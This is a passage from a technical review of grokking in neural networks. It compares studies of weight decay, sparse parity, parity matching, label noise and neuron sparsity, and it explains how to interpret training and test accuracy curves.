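The formula gives the right order of magnitude for modular arithmetic. For addition modulo 97, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, V fell from 4,297 to 307 on average, so the formula predicts a delay of about 1,320 steps. The measured average was 950. For multiplication, V fell from 9,622 to 394, giving a prediction of about 1,600 steps, less than half of the measured 3,320. If 2ηλ is replaced by the shrinkage rates that Truong and colleagues fitted to their runs, the predictions become about 1,820 and 2,050 steps. Either way, most of the difference between the two tasks remains unexplained.

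Changing the weight decay gives more direct evidence. Truong and colleagues trained ten networks on addition at each of several strengths.

| Weight decay λ | Runs that generalised | Average steps to 99% test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | none within 15,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | none |

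Stronger weight decay (λ) led to earlier generalisation for values between 0.1 and 1, as the usual explanation predicts. Very strong decay prevented generalisation, probably because the networks could no longer build up the weights they needed. Truong and colleagues interpret the result at 0.01 as a failure to grok, but the runs were too short to show that. If the time to generalise is proportional to 1/λ, those runs would have needed about 127,000 steps.

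### Sparse parity with and without a delay

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, report long plateaus on sparse parity. They trained networks with one hidden layer by plain stochastic gradient descent, and test accuracy took thousands of epochs (passes through the training set) to reach 95%. Truong and colleagues found no delay in any of 15 runs, and Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, found none either. Sager and colleagues' standard optimiser is Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight. Truong and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient.

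| Study | Bits | Relevant bits | Training examples | Optimiser | Runs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob | 400 | 2 | – | plain, batches of 32 | – | 95% on the test set after 7,873 epochs |
| Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob | 100 | 3 | – | plain, batches of 32 | – | 95% after 1,784 epochs |
| Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob | 50 | 4 | – | plain, batches of 32 | – | 95% after 5,273 epochs |
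| Truong and colleagues | 20 | 3 | "abundant" | AdamW | 5 | no delay |
| Truong and colleagues | 30 | 3 | "abundant" | AdamW | 5 | no delay |
| Truong and colleagues | 40 | 3 | "abundant" | AdamW | 5 | test accuracy rose 120 steps before training accuracy |
| Sager and colleagues | 20 | 3 | about 2,000 | Adam, full batch | 3 | no delay |
| Sager and colleagues | 20 | 3 | about 300 | Adam, full batch | 3 | no delay |

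(A dash marks a number missing from the description of the experiment.)

Two other 2026 studies treat the task as one that does produce grokking. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms* uses it as one of two grokking benchmarks, with 40 bits of which the first three are relevant. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) analyses 24 sparse-parity runs that were trained with AdamW and showed a delay. Lin and Wang selected runs with a clear plateau, so the 24 runs show that delays happen but not how often.

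Part of the disagreement is about what the numbers measure. The rows for Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob give epochs from the start of training, whereas Truong and colleagues measure delay from the point where training accuracy is already high. If a network stays at chance on the training and held-out sets for 5,000 epochs and then reaches high accuracy on both at the same time, it has a long plateau but no delay.

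The optimiser probably explains part of the delay too. Egalitarian gradient descent, which Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob propose, splits a layer's gradient into perpendicular directions and takes steps of equal length along them. On the same three tasks it reached 95% after 109, 115 and 254 epochs, 15 to 72 times sooner than plain gradient descent. Adam also evens out step sizes, though weight by weight. But Lin and Wang's runs show that an Adam-family optimiser does not always remove the delay.

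The tasks also differ in size. The number of possible sets of relevant positions is 1,140 for three positions in 20 bits, 9,880 for three in 40 bits, and between 79,800 and 230,300 for the three tasks with long plateaus. Longer strings also make memorising easier. A single threshold unit can usually fit arbitrary labels on up to about two random examples per input bit, which is 800 examples for 400 bits and 40 for 20 bits. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob's timings suggest a training set of several hundred examples, since an epoch took about 50 milliseconds and each batch in their modular-addition runs took two to three milliseconds. If so, one unit could have memorised most or all of the 400-bit examples.

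Truong and colleagues also use stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights by 0.1% per step, between two and 100 times as fast as in the settings that produced the long plateaus. Decay that strong may stop a network from memorising in the first place.

None of this fully explains why AdamW produced a delay in Lin and Wang's runs but not in Truong and colleagues' 40-bit runs. The most likely reason is the amount of data. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms* reports that Kumar and colleagues (2024) found delays only with an intermediate number of examples, enough for the network to eventually learn useful features but few enough that it could fit the examples without those features. The 300 examples in Sager and colleagues' smaller experiment may exceed that range for 20-bit strings. Testing this explanation would require training on one task with several sample sizes and both kinds of optimiser,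 keeping everything else fixed.

Truong and colleagues regard their sparse-parity runs as confirming their theory. They argue that a delay between memorisation and generalisation requires the weights to be larger at memorisation than after generalisation, whereas in these runs the squared norm grew by a factor of 1.64 to 1.97 after training accuracy became high. But their proof assumes that the norm falls once the network fits the training labels, so the theorem doesn't cover these runs. The networks also already classified new strings correctly at the point labelled "memorisation", so there is no sign that they had memorised anything.

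### Delays without memorising

Test accuracy can lag far behind training accuracy even in a model that cannot memorise. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob analyse a model with two weights, where the label is the sign of the first input. The second input is irrelevant and has a tiny variance ε, but its weight starts large. All training points lie far from the true boundary, so the second input hardly affects the model's predictions on them and training accuracy soon reaches 100%. The test points come from a narrow wedge beside the boundary, where the second input decides the model's answer. The model gets all of them wrong until the second weight has shrunk, and each training step multiplies that weight by 1 − ηε, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, halving it takes about 6,900 steps.

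Two weights cannot store the labels of thousands of examples, so this delay comes entirely from slow learning in one direction. But the delay depends on an unusual test set, because most ordinary test points would lie outside the wedge and the model would classify them correctly from early on.

A late rise in test accuracy does not show that a network memorised first. Parity provides stronger evidence of this, because Barak and colleagues' networks had long plateaus on streams of fresh strings, with no fixed training set to memorise. Kumar and colleagues also obtained delayed generalisation without weight decay. In their explanation, a network first fits the data with features close to its random starting ones and only later learns features that suit the task. So even a network that did memorise may have come to generalise by some means other than shrinking its weights.

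### Parity matching

Lin and Wang tested the effect of weight decay by briefly changing it partway through training. Their main task is parity matching, in which the network must decide whether two integers have the same parity. The pair 55 and 53 is labelled 1, and the pair 55 and 54 is labelled 0. The inputs are "integer indices". If this means that each integer is a separate symbol, the network can't use the final digit to determine parity and has to sort the integers into two groups by combining pairs. For example, if 55 matches 53, and 53 does not match 8, then 55 does not match 8.

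In the run Lin and Wang describe in most detail, training accuracy reached 100% at epoch 375, but test accuracy did not reach 95% until about epoch 9,600. They copied the complete state of training at 331 points along the plateau. In each copy they raised or lowered the weight decay for a short time, restored it, and recorded when the copy generalised. They tried ten different changes at every point, which produced 3,310 copies from this run alone.

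When Lin and Wang changed the decay before about epoch 5,000, the size and direction of the change had no consistent effect on when a copy generalised. From roughly epoch 5,000 to 5,500 onwards, copies generalised earlier the more the decay was raised, and later the more it was lowered. Test accuracy was still at chance then, so the network had changed internally thousands of epochs before test accuracy rose. The same pattern appeared across 30 parity-matching runs, the 24 sparse-parity runs and 16 runs of modular addition.

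Lin and Wang also checked whether the copies reached the same solution as the original run. They took the weights of both networks at the moment each first reached 95% on the test set, and measured the test loss at 51 points on the straight line between them. The loss rose steeply in the middle after early changes in weight decay, which suggests two different solutions, but hardly rose after late changes. Late changes therefore affected when the network generalised, but had little effect on which solution it reached.

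Lin and Wang made changes to copies of the original run at points only 500 epochs apart, on either side of the point where the order emerged, and followed both sets for several thousand epochs. The earlier copies moved away from the original run, while the later ones largely stayed with it. This is evidence against the simple explanation that late copies had less time to drift away.

These results support the idea that weight decay controls the rate of progress late in the plateau, but they do not fit Truong and colleagues' formula. In the 30 parity-matching runs, the norm of the weights stayed within about 4% of its value when the model first fitted the training labels. The formula calculates the delay from the fall in the norm, so it would predict almost no delay.

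### Wrong labels and separate neurons

Wrong training labels make memorisation visible in the training curve. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a network that follows the rule exactly scores 95% on the training set, and a higher score requires memorising some of the wrong labels. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms* describes an experiment of this kind by Xu and colleagues (2023), with points in four clusters arranged like the four cases of XOR. The network soon fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, while its accuracy on correctly labelled test points stayed near chance. Test accuracy later became nearly optimal, but the network still gave the wrong answers it had memorised for the mislabelled training points. This differs from the usual explanation, which suggests that the general solution replaces the memorised one.

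*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, the label-noise study of arithmetic networks, tries to attribute memorising and generalising to different neurons. Deleting neurons can test this division. If 5% of the training labels are wrong, deleting the neurons that memorise them should lower training accuracy to about 95% and leave test accuracy unchanged. Deleting the neurons that do the arithmetic should ruin test accuracy. If both deletions damage both scores, the two functions are not separated by neuron.

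For sparse parity, a 2023 study by Merrill and colleagues proposed a similar division over time. As *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms* summarises it, a large group of neurons first fits the training data without generalising. A much smaller group then grows quickly and can reproduce the network's answers by itself. A fall in the number of active neurons may therefore seem to be a sign that the network is learning the rule.

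Sager and colleagues' results are a warning against that inference. They measure how evenly a layer uses its n neurons by

(a₁ + … + aₙ)² / (n(a₁² + … + aₙ²))

where aⱼ is the norm of the weights that lead out of neuron j. The result is 1 if all neurons have equal weight and 1/n if only one is in use. During the delay on modular addition, it fell from 0.997 to between 0.59 and 0.67. Sager and colleagues then rescaled the gradients so that every neuron received a signal of the same size. The value now ended at 0.99, and the networks still generalised, with 97.6% test accuracy compared with 99.8%. On sparse parity with 2,000 examples, ordinary networks ended at 0.15 and rescaled ones at 0.96, and both scored 100% on new strings. The small group of neurons was a product of the training method, and the rule did not require it.

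### How to read a curve

A gap between training and test accuracy shows that the network does not generalise yet. It does not show how the network fits its training examples, or rule out generalisation with more training. For example, an experimenter who stopped training on Power and colleagues' division table at 100,000 steps would have missed the rise in test accuracy.

When both curves rise together, the network probably learned something general as it fitted the data, provided that no test input also occurs in the training set. But a network tested only every 1,000 steps can memorise and then generalise between two tests, and the curves will still appear to rise together.

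Accuracy can jump even when the network changes gradually, as in the toy calculation above, where the error shrank at a constant rate. A logarithmic horizontal axis can also exaggerate a jump, because a rise lasting from step 500,000 to step 1,000,000 takes up the same width as one lasting from step 5 to step 10.

Measurements inside the network can show progress that does not appear in accuracy, but a measurement that works on one task may fail on another. On parity matching, Lin and Wang tried three measurements developed for other tasks. One began to improve only about 50 epochs before the test loss, one changed at about the same time as the test loss, and one levelled off early in training. Barak and colleagues' comparison with networks trained on random labels is a useful check on any such measurement.

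Interventions are stronger evidence because they show what the outcome depends on. Deleting neurons tests whether the network needs them, and changing the weight decay in copies of a run tests whether decay controls when the network generalises. The second method requires training each copy until it generalises, so it can help explain a delay afterwards but cannot help an experimenter decide whether to continue a run that is still performing at chance.
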